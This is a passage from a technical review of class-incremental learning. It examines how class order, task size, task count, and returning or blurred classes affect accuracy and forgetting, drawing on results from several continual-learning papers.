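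*The Lie of the Average* uses the same theory to argue that higher similarity between tasks lowers the error. Its proof treats the best weights for a task as a sum of class vectors, so tasks with similar classes have similar weights. The last step keeps only the similarities between neighbouring tasks, although $D_i$ includes all pairs. The result is therefore better read as a reason to try the score $S$ than as proof that $S$ ranks orders correctly. In the six-class experiments, accuracy rose with $S$ for most but not all methods.

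### When the order stops mattering

*Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* instead concludes from the formulas that accuracy and forgetting vary less across class orders when the sum of squared distances between the tasks' best weights is larger. Dissimilar tasks would then make a learner less sensitive to order.

This is not correct as stated. If we double all the distances in the example, so that the best weights lie at 0, 2 and 10, the two errors become 26.8 and 38.8, and the gap between the orders grows from 3 to 12. The paper's proof also assumes that the distances become more uniform as they grow, and the result depends on this uniformity. If every task is equally far from every other, all the $D_i$ are equal and the formula gives the same error for every order, whether the tasks are close together or far apart.

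The method that the paper proposes, Graph-Driven Dynamic Similarity Grouping, tries to place dissimilar classes together:

- A frozen pretrained network computes the mean features of each class. Two classes count as similar if the distance between their means is no larger than the typical distance of images from their own mean, using the more spread-out class of the two.
- A new class joins an existing group only if it is dissimilar to every class already there.
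- The method draws a graph of the remaining classes with a line between each similar pair. It then colours the graph so that no line joins two classes of the same colour, and each colour becomes a new group.
- Each group has its own classifier, fitted by ridge regression on randomly expanded features, as in RanPAC.
- At test time, a separate model predicts the group from the image's distances to the class means, and that group's classifier chooses the class.

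If the classes are cats, dogs, cars and trucks, the method could group cats with cars and dogs with trucks. Neither classifier then has to separate two similar classes, whatever order the classes arrive in.

### Why the two findings are compatible

One paper links similar tasks to higher accuracy, and the other links dissimilar tasks to accuracy that varies less with class order. Both could be true, because accuracy can be higher on similar tasks and still vary more from one order to another. The papers also compare different sets of classes.

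EDGE divides a fixed set of classes among tasks, so the total similarity across all pairs of classes is constant. In the four-class example, the total is 2.6. The grouped order has 0.8 between tasks and 1.8 within them, while the mixed order has 2.2 between tasks and 0.4 within them. The "similar tasks" in *The Lie of the Average* therefore each contain dissimilar classes.

The grouping method has more freedom because it decides which classes share a classifier. It can put similar classes in different groups, so that the classes in each group are dissimilar both within and between tasks. For example, EDGE's easy order puts cats and dogs in different tasks, while the grouping method assigns them to different classifiers.

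The model that predicts the group must then distinguish cats from dogs. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* reports that accuracy within a group can be close to 100%, so overall accuracy depends mostly on predicting the right group. Task prediction divides the problem in the same way, but with tasks instead of groups. The group predictor needs training examples of each group, but the paper doesn't explain how it still recognises earlier classes once their images are gone.

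The results show a clear gain in accuracy but not in robustness. The table compares the method with RanPAC on four image collections in ten tasks, giving the mean final accuracy in per cent and the variation over three seeds.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs | OmniBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 90.50 ± 0.34 | 89.23 ± 0.36 | 85.37 ± 0.41 | 78.86 ± 0.16 |
| Similarity grouping | 94.00 ± 0.03 | 91.64 ± 1.86 | 92.64 ± 0.48 | 87.33 ± 0.32 |

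Grouping is 2.4 to 8.5 points more accurate, but its accuracy varies more than RanPAC's on three of the four collections. Three seeds are too few to measure this variation well. Another test in the paper used ten class orders and measured how much the accuracy on each task changed between orders. Grouping varied least, but it was compared only with earlier methods designed to resist changes of order, not with RanPAC. Testing grouping and RanPAC on the same ten orders would show whether grouping adds any robustness beyond what frozen features provide.

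## How task size, task number and returning classes change the difficulty

A benchmark's designer decides how many classes each task contains, how many tasks there are and whether a class can appear in more than one task. These choices affect accuracy even if the images and the class order stay the same. They also determine how many pairs of classes a model must tell apart without training on them together.

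### Pairs of classes that never share a task

If $N$ classes fall into $n$ tasks of sizes $M_1, \dots, M_n$, the share of pairs that never appear in the same task is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} M_t (M_t - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs. With ten tasks of ten classes each, 10 × 45 = 450 pairs have both classes in the same task, and the other 4,500 (90.9%) have their classes in different tasks. The last column of the table assumes a fixed memory of 2,000 exemplars.

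| Division of 100 classes | Pairs never in the same task | Training stages after the first | Exemplars per old class in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks of 50 | 50.5% | 1 | 40 |
| 5 tasks of 20 | 80.8% | 4 | 25 |
| 10 tasks of 10 | 90.9% | 9 | 22 |
| 20 tasks of 5 | 96.0% | 19 | 21 |
| 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 73.2% | 10 | 21 |
| 100 tasks of 1 | 100% | 99 | 20 |

The share rises steeply at first and then levels off. It helps explain why inter-task confusion grows as tasks become smaller, and why a large first task makes a benchmark easier. It is also consistent with Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' finding that features for separating tasks help more with 20 tasks than with 10.

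But the calculation gives cat and dog, which are easy to confuse, the same weight as cat and truck. It also leaves out the number of training stages, which roughly doubles between ten tasks and twenty, and each stage can damage the features and shift the scores. It doesn't account for exemplars either. With replay, every pair of classes eventually appears in the same training stage, though one of the two may have only about 20 images.

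### Ten tasks compared with twenty

Ma and Zhu tested five methods with both ten and twenty tasks, storing 20 exemplars per class each time. The table gives the final percentage accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.39 | 43.20 | 24.38 | 17.62 |
| FOSTER | 49.30 | 47.34 | 20.88 | 15.28 |
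| MEMO | 51.70 | 48.93 | 34.98 | 22.78 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 50.75 | 50.34 | 40.28 | 25.82 |
| TagFex | 55.99 | 51.48 | 41.70 | 31.36 |

On average, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 9.9 points on ImageNet-100. Both datasets have 100 classes, so the share of class pairs split between different tasks rises equally in both, from 90.9% to 96.0%. That rise therefore can't explain why accuracy fell more on ImageNet-100. Adding the Temporal-Adjusted Loss raised accuracy, but accuracy on ImageNet-100 still fell by an average of 8.7 points.

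The amount of replay may be part of the reason. With more stages, the network trains on its exemplars more often. One pass over the data of every stage includes 9,000 exemplar images with ten tasks and 19,000 with twenty. Relative to the number of new images, replay grows from 18% to 38% on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000, but only from 7% to 15% on ImageNet-100, which has 130,000. The extra replay could therefore offset more of the harm from extra stages on CIFAR-100. The datasets also differ in image size, and the experiments use different networks, so this is only one possible explanation.

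Final accuracy can also hide a decline at intermediate stages. For Dynamically Expandable Representation on CIFAR-100, final accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but average incremental accuracy fell from 63.53% to 57.47%. This method adds capacity for every task, so it also ended up with a larger network after twenty tasks.

In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler problem to study the division into tasks by itself. They trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of another network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. They could then cut the path into few or many tasks while keeping total training constant.

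When the path was cut more finely, the trained network had larger errors on the parts least like the last task. It better retained the parts that resembled the last task, even when they came much earlier. The experiment has no classes, so softmax and class imbalance play no role. Measured forgetting can therefore depend on where the experimenter draws the task boundaries, even when the underlying sequence of problems is the same.

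### Starting with half of the classes

Many experiments begin with 50 classes and add the rest in small tasks. The survey that compared five bias corrections with finetuning also tested this split on CIFAR-100, adding ten tasks of five classes each after the first 50. Almost all methods did better than with ten equal tasks, probably because starting with 50 classes gives the model more varied features.

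The benefit was especially clear for a network whose feature extractor was frozen after the first task while its head continued training with exemplars. With ten equal tasks and 2,000 exemplars, this network had reached only 11.3%, compared with 37.9% when the whole network kept training. LUCIR and EWC with exemplars also improved a lot. The survey suggests that LUCIR's weaker results with equal tasks may come from the lack of a large first task.

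A large first task can inflate the score of a method that learns little afterwards. For example, a network could classify the first 50 classes with 75% accuracy, then stop learning and never predict a new class.

| Division of 100 classes | Final accuracy | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks of 10 | 7.5% | 22.0% |
| 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 37.5% | 52.4% |

The table assumes 75% accuracy on the first task in both cases. With the large first task, a network that never learns the later classes almost matches the final accuracy that finetuning with 2,000 exemplars reached on ten equal tasks. Its average incremental accuracy is even higher, because the first 50 classes make up most of the test set at nearly every stage.

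The survey recommends frozen features as a baseline whenever the first task is large or the network is pretrained. Reporting accuracy separately for the first 50 classes and the later ones would also reveal the problem, because the hypothetical network would score 75% on the first group and 0% on the second.

### One class at a time

At the other extreme, each task contains a single class. The network then learns nothing from a softmax over the current task's classes, because the only class always gets a probability of 1. With a softmax over all classes but no exemplars, the network can label every picture with the newest class, as it did when Churamani and colleagues added one facial expression at a time. In the product of within-task and task prediction, the within-task factor is always 1, so only task prediction is left to solve. Van de Ven and colleagues explicitly allow single-class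 tasks in their definition of class-incremental learning.

Korte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prabhu and colleagues in which methods that learn prompts for a pretrained network collapsed as the number of classes per task fell to one. A likely reason is that many of these methods leave old classes out of the loss.

Replay can avoid the problem. With ER-ACE, an incoming batch with only one class produces no loss, but the network can still learn that class from exemplars, whose loss compares them with all classes. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an average of one class per incoming batch, *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* reports 32.8% accuracy for ER-ACE and 23.1% for plain replay. Class means and separate generative models don't have this problem, since they summarise each class on its own.

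### Tasks of different sizes

Most benchmarks put the same number of classes in each task, apart from a larger first one. In practice, one update might add a single class and the next might add fifteen. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* uses a collection of plant and animal images split into 26 tasks with very different numbers of classes, but the number of images per class also varies, so results on it can't isolate the effect of task size.

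Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly in *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning*. For a given number of classes and tasks, they generated task sizes between a minimum and a maximum (1 and 15 classes on CIFAR-100) and arranged them in ascending, descending or jumbled order. The equal and unequal versions used the same sequence of classes and the same number of tasks, so they differed only in where the task boundaries fell.

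By the pair calculation, unequal tasks should be slightly easier, because equal sizes always separate the most pairs for a given number of tasks. Ten equal tasks separate 90.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for six tasks of 15 classes, one of seven and three of one.

In the experiments, however, each of the eight methods lost accuracy on both datasets it was tested on. The table gives some of the final accuracies for the jumbled order, in per cent and averaged over five seeds. CARS is a dataset of car models, and the four methods tested on it start from a pretrained network.

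| Method and dataset | Equal tasks | Unequal tasks | Unequal tasks with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | 49.80 | 42.96 | 49.24 |
| iCaRL, ImageNet-100 | 51.54 | 36.44 | 43.10 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation, CIFAR-100 | 60.55 | 58.21 | 60.21 |
| TagFex, CIFAR-100 | 71.91 | 70.02 | 71.56 |
| MOS, CARS | 70.66 | 67.04 | 69.90 |
| TUNA, CARS | 76.71 | 67.77 | 75.37 |
| MoAL, CARS | 62.42 | 25.41 | 53.58 |
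| CL-LoRA, CARS | 61.26 | 21.17 | 35.63 |

The drops range from 1.9 to 40.1 points. The two collapses on CARS varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8.0 points for MoAL and 10.4 for CL-LoRA. The same two methods lost only six to seven points on ImageNet-A, so irregular task sizes don't always cause such large drops.

The order of task sizes also matters. CL-LoRA did especially badly when large tasks came first, while many other methods did worse when small tasks came first. Making the sizes more extreme did not steadily increase the difficulty. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stream with varied medium-sized tasks can be more irregular than one with mostly very small and very large tasks.

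Final accuracy is the better measure for these comparisons. At each stage, the equal and unequal versions have covered different numbers of classes, so their average incremental accuracies are measured on different tests. If small tasks come first, for instance, many of the averaged stages have only a few possible answers. Comparisons with other studies are also risky, since iCaRL's 51.54% on ImageNet-100 is more than twice what Ma and Zhu reported for it with ten tasks.

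Xu and colleagues think that unequal task sizes hurt pretrained methods most when all tasks share a component that combines or adjusts what the network has learned. A task with two classes requires much less separation than a task with fifteen, so the features from the two may not be comparable. MOS, which trains a separate set of added weights for each task, lost only 3.6 points on CARS. TUNA, the best method with equal tasks, still led MOS with unequal ones by 0.7 points on CARS and 4.9 on ImageNet-A, although the paper describes it as clearly worse than MOS in that setting. TUNA did lose more accuracy than MOS on both datasets, which fits the explanation.

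### Why weight alignment needs several new classes

The four methods in the comparison that train from scratch all use weight alignment, which shrinks the new classes' weight vectors until their average length matches that of the old classes. With few new classes, this average becomes unreliable. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the lengths among new classes and $C_t$ is the number of new classes, the variance of the average is approximately

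$$\text{Var}(\mu_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C_t}$$

Suppose old weight vectors have an average length of 1.0, and new ones have a typical length of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With fifteen new classes, their average length will usually be between 1.52 and 1.68, so alignment multiplies the new vectors by 0.60 to 0.66. With one new class, the length will usually be between 1.3 and 1.9, so the factor ranges from 0.53 to 0.77.

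When a task adds a single class, alignment always sets its weight vector to the average length of the old ones, which removes any useful difference in length between that class and the others. Zhao and colleagues had found that giving every class the same length worked less well than matching the averages, and with single-class tasks the two procedures have the same effect on the new class.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to apply only part of the correction when there are few new classes:

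$$\gamma_t = (1 - \eta_t) + \eta_t \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \eta_t = 1 - (1 - \eta_{\min}) \exp\left( -\frac{C_t - 1}{\tau} \right)$$

Setting $\eta_t = 1$ gives ordinary weight alignment, and setting $\eta_t = 0$ leaves the weights unchanged. The constant $\eta_{\min}$ is the correction strength for a single new class, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the strength grows with the number of new classes. If $\eta_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 5, a single new class of length 1.6 gets a factor of 0.81, compared with 0.625 under the full correction. Fifteen new classes with the same average length get 0.64, which is close to the full correction.

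Moving the factor towards 1 reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias, since the vector of the single new class is still 1.3 times as long as the old average. Moving it towards its typical value in earlier tasks instead might reduce the noise without leaving this bias.

### Giving every class the same weight in the loss

Task size also changes how much each class contributes to the loss. Suppose the memory holds 20 exemplars for each of 50 old classes, and every new class has 500 images. If one new class arrives, it makes up 33% of the training data and the old classes make up 67%. If fifteen arrive, each makes up only 6%, and the old classes together make up 12%. Each new class has 25 times as many images as each old one in both cases, but the larger task shifts the training data from mostly old classes to mostly new ones.

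Xu and colleagues therefore average the loss within each class in a batch and then average over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CWM}} = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{batch}}|} \sum_{c \in C_{\text{batch}}} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $C_{\text{batch}}$ is the set of classes in the batch and $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$. If a batch contains twelve cows, three cats and one dog, ordinary cross-entropy gives the classes 75%, 19% and 6% of the weight, while the new loss gives each class a third.

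On CIFAR-100 with unequal tasks, this loss raised iCaRL's final accuracy from 42.96% to 45.29%, and the partial alignment then raised it to 49.24%. For Dynamically Expandable Representation, the loss accounted for 1.8 of the 2.0 points gained.

Pretrained methods use several kinds of classifier, so they have no common set of weight vectors to align. Xu and colleagues instead train a small correction to the features after each task, with everything else frozen. They train it on the current features and on 20 artificial features per old class, sampled using that class's stored mean and standard deviation. A penalty keeps the corrected features close to the originals. With the new loss and this correction, TUNA reached 75.37% on CARS. This fell to 71.13% without the artificial features, but only to 74.84% without the penalty.

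The remedies recover much of the lost accuracy, but the main comparisons apply them only to tasks of unequal size. A loss that balances classes would probably help with equal-sized tasks too, as earlier corrections for imbalance did. Part of the recovery may therefore have little to do with varying task sizes.

### Letting classes return

So far, each class has belonged to only one task. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a more general setting in which each image can come from any of the underlying groups of classes. If $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the data of group $c$, image $i$ at training stage $t$ comes from the mixture

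$$\sum_{c} p_c^{t,i}\, \mathcal{D}_c$$

where the probabilities $p_c^{t,i}$ add up to 1. In a disjoint benchmark, one group has probability 1 throughout a stage and never appears again. If the group with cats and dogs later regains a probability above zero, its classes return. If the probabilities change gradually, the boundary between tasks is blurred. The model must still name the class of each test image without a task label.

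Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* that researchers rely too heavily on disjoint tasks. A self-driving car or a robot that handles objects will usually encounter the same things again. They argue that banning repetition exaggerates forgetting and makes replay look more necessary than it would be in such environments. It also draws attention away from other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn faster or running on small devices.

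They add that repetition carries information, because something that never recurs may not be worth remembering. This is reasonable for some systems but not all, since a rare disease may be absent from years of training data and still be important to recognise.

They propose building streams with repetition from any dataset by choosing the classes for each task and dividing each class's images equally among the tasks it appears in. If a class has 100 images and appears in four tasks, each task gets 25 different images. Their paper contains no new experiments, but it cites 2019 work by Stojanov and colleagues in which even a little repetition of objects helped, and more repetition brought results close to joint training.

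### From disjoint tasks to full repetition

*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing experiments on returning classes. One of its procedures gives each task a fixed number of slots and fills each slot with images of one class. Every image appears exactly once in the stream, but a class can appear in several tasks. Dividing MNIST into five tasks with two slots each produces ordinary Split MNIST, while using ten slots per task puts all ten digits in every task.

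When classes return in later tasks, fewer pairs of classes never share a task. If 100 classes are split into ten tasks of ten, 90.9% of pairs never share a task. With 20 classes per task, each class appears in two tasks, and the share drops to roughly 62%. With 50 classes per task, each class appears in five tasks, and the share falls below 1%.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the advantage of replay shrank as repetition increased, but other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. LwF, which stores no images, gained the most, and on Tiny ImageNet it quickly caught up with replay and then overtook it. Returning classes probably help distillation because the network then compares its outputs with those of its earlier version on images that include old classes, which suit the comparison better.

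EWC worked best with very weak protection, and strong protection lowered its accuracy to that of finetuning. Holding the weights in place evidently helps little when old classes return in the training data.

A second procedure creates long streams in which both classes and images can repeat. Hemati and colleagues used 500 tasks, and once a class had appeared, it had a 20% chance of appearing in each later task. Early in the stream, accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as a task omitted it. Later, accuracy on missing classes rose, even with plain finetuning. Between task 100 and task 500, the accuracy gap between finetuning and replay with 2,000 exemplars shrank from about 25 points to 7.

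Two classes that have both appeared by task 100 should share about 16 of the remaining 400 tasks (400 × 0.2²). The network can therefore learn to distinguish almost every pair directly, over many tasks. It also trains for much longer than in a ten-task benchmark, which probably contributes to the improvement. The weights in the early layers soon stopped changing much, while those in the later layers kept changing throughout the stream.

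### Rare classes are still forgotten

Overall accuracy in such streams can be high despite severe forgetting. Hemati and colleagues also tested streams in which some classes appeared in every task after their introduction, while the others, the rare classes, had a 10% chance of returning in each later task. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 when 30% of the classes were rare. All the classes absent from the last task were rare.

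| Method | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 7.3 | 49.0 |
| Replay, memory follows the stream's frequencies | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| Replay, equal memory for each class | 34.5 | 55.3 |
| Replay, more memory for rare classes | 44.7 | 57.8 |
| ER-ACE, equal memory for each class | 50.7 | 60.3 |
| ER-ACE, more memory for rare classes | 65.3 | 58.8 |

Finetuning's overall accuracy is only two points below that of the weakest form of replay, yet it has forgotten almost all the absent classes. Its accuracy on the frequent classes must therefore be about 65%. The bias now favours frequent classes as well as recent ones, as the argument from Bayes' rule would predict.

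Giving rare classes more memory helps because frequent classes return anyway and need fewer exemplars. But with ER-ACE, the larger share of memory raised accuracy on absent classes by 14.6 points while lowering accuracy over all classes by 1.5 points.

A later task can bring back a type of image with new classes. The survey of bias corrections tested this by cycling four times through collections of flowers, birds, human actions and aircraft, with ten new classes in each task. For two of the methods that used exemplars and distillation, forgetting of the first tasks increased when a new task came from the same collection and eased slightly during less similar tasks. New kinds of flowers compete most directly with old kinds, so repeating a subject can increase forgetting even when the classes are new.

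### Blurred task boundaries

Moving a small part of each class's data into other tasks can also blur the boundaries between tasks. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), 90% of each task's images came from its own two classes and 10% from the other eight. Forgetting was less severe than with disjoint tasks, but with a memory of 500 randomly chosen images, final accuracy on the five tasks, from oldest to newest, was still 0%, 3.45%, 9.85%, 54.67% and 78.76%.

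Class imbalance in the incoming data explains why so much bias remained. Each task had 1,000 training images, with about 450 from each of its own classes and about 12 from each of the others. Each new class was therefore about 36 times as common as each of the others, a larger imbalance than in the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks with 2,000 exemplars.

*Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) introduced a widely used design that blurs task boundaries, trains the model in a single pass and tests it at any point in the stream. Some classes appear in only one task, and the rest, the blurred classes, appear in every task but mostly in one. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* uses a version with ten CIFAR-100 tasks in which half of the classes are blurred. Each blurred class has 410 of its 500 images in its main task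 and ten in each of the other nine.

A newer design, described in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (2023), also varies the number of disjoint and blurred classes from task to task. The paper reports that the model neglects classes with few images and favours those with many. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses this design to test methods that receive no information about task boundaries.

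Blurring usually raises accuracy, but bias correction remains useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with ER-ACE, increasing the average number of classes per incoming batch from one to five raised the accuracy of plain replay from 23.1% to 34.4% and that of ER-ACE from 32.8% to 44.5%, so ER-ACE's lead stayed at about ten points. In *CBA* (2023), adding a module that corrects the classifier's bias raised the accuracy of replay on CIFAR-10 with 10% blurring and 200 exemplars from 44.15% to 48.42%, and reduced measured forgetting from 40.33 to 30.60 points.

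Accuracy over time is hard to compare between blurred and disjoint streams. In *Rainbow Memory* (2021), accuracy falls from task to task when tasks are disjoint and rises when they are blurred. With disjoint tasks, the test set gains new classes at each stage. With blurred tasks, it contains all classes from the beginning and the network gradually sees more images of each, so accuracy can rise even if the network is still forgetting.

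### The case for keeping disjoint tasks

Van de Ven and colleagues defend disjoint tasks as a convenient way to study challenges in isolation, although they acknowledge that real data rarely change so neatly. If classes never return, a network can't learn to separate cats from cows by training on both together later, so success must come from the method. In a stream with frequent repetition, even finetuning eventually does fairly well, so a good score is weaker evidence that the method prevents forgetting. Cossu and colleagues also accept that disjoint benchmarks are easy to build from existing datasets and will remain useful.

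The objection to disjoint tasks is that they have become the default goal as well as a test. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that the assumptions of classical continual learning are design choices from the field's early days, not part of its wider aim. These assumptions can also change which method looks best, as LwF's results on Tiny ImageNet show. Methods may depend on clear task boundaries in ways that a disjoint benchmark never reveals. For example, distillation needs a copy of the network from before the current task, but when tasks blur together, there is no obvious time to save one.

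Disjoint tasks are a good test of whether a method can separate classes that it never trains on together, but a poor basis for predicting how much a system will forget when most classes return, or for deciding how much memory it needs. The slot procedure of Hemati and colleagues can serve both purposes, because a researcher can increase repetition step by step while using the same images. Researchers who use it this way should report accuracy on rare and absent classes separately, since average accuracy can be high even when the network has forgotten them.
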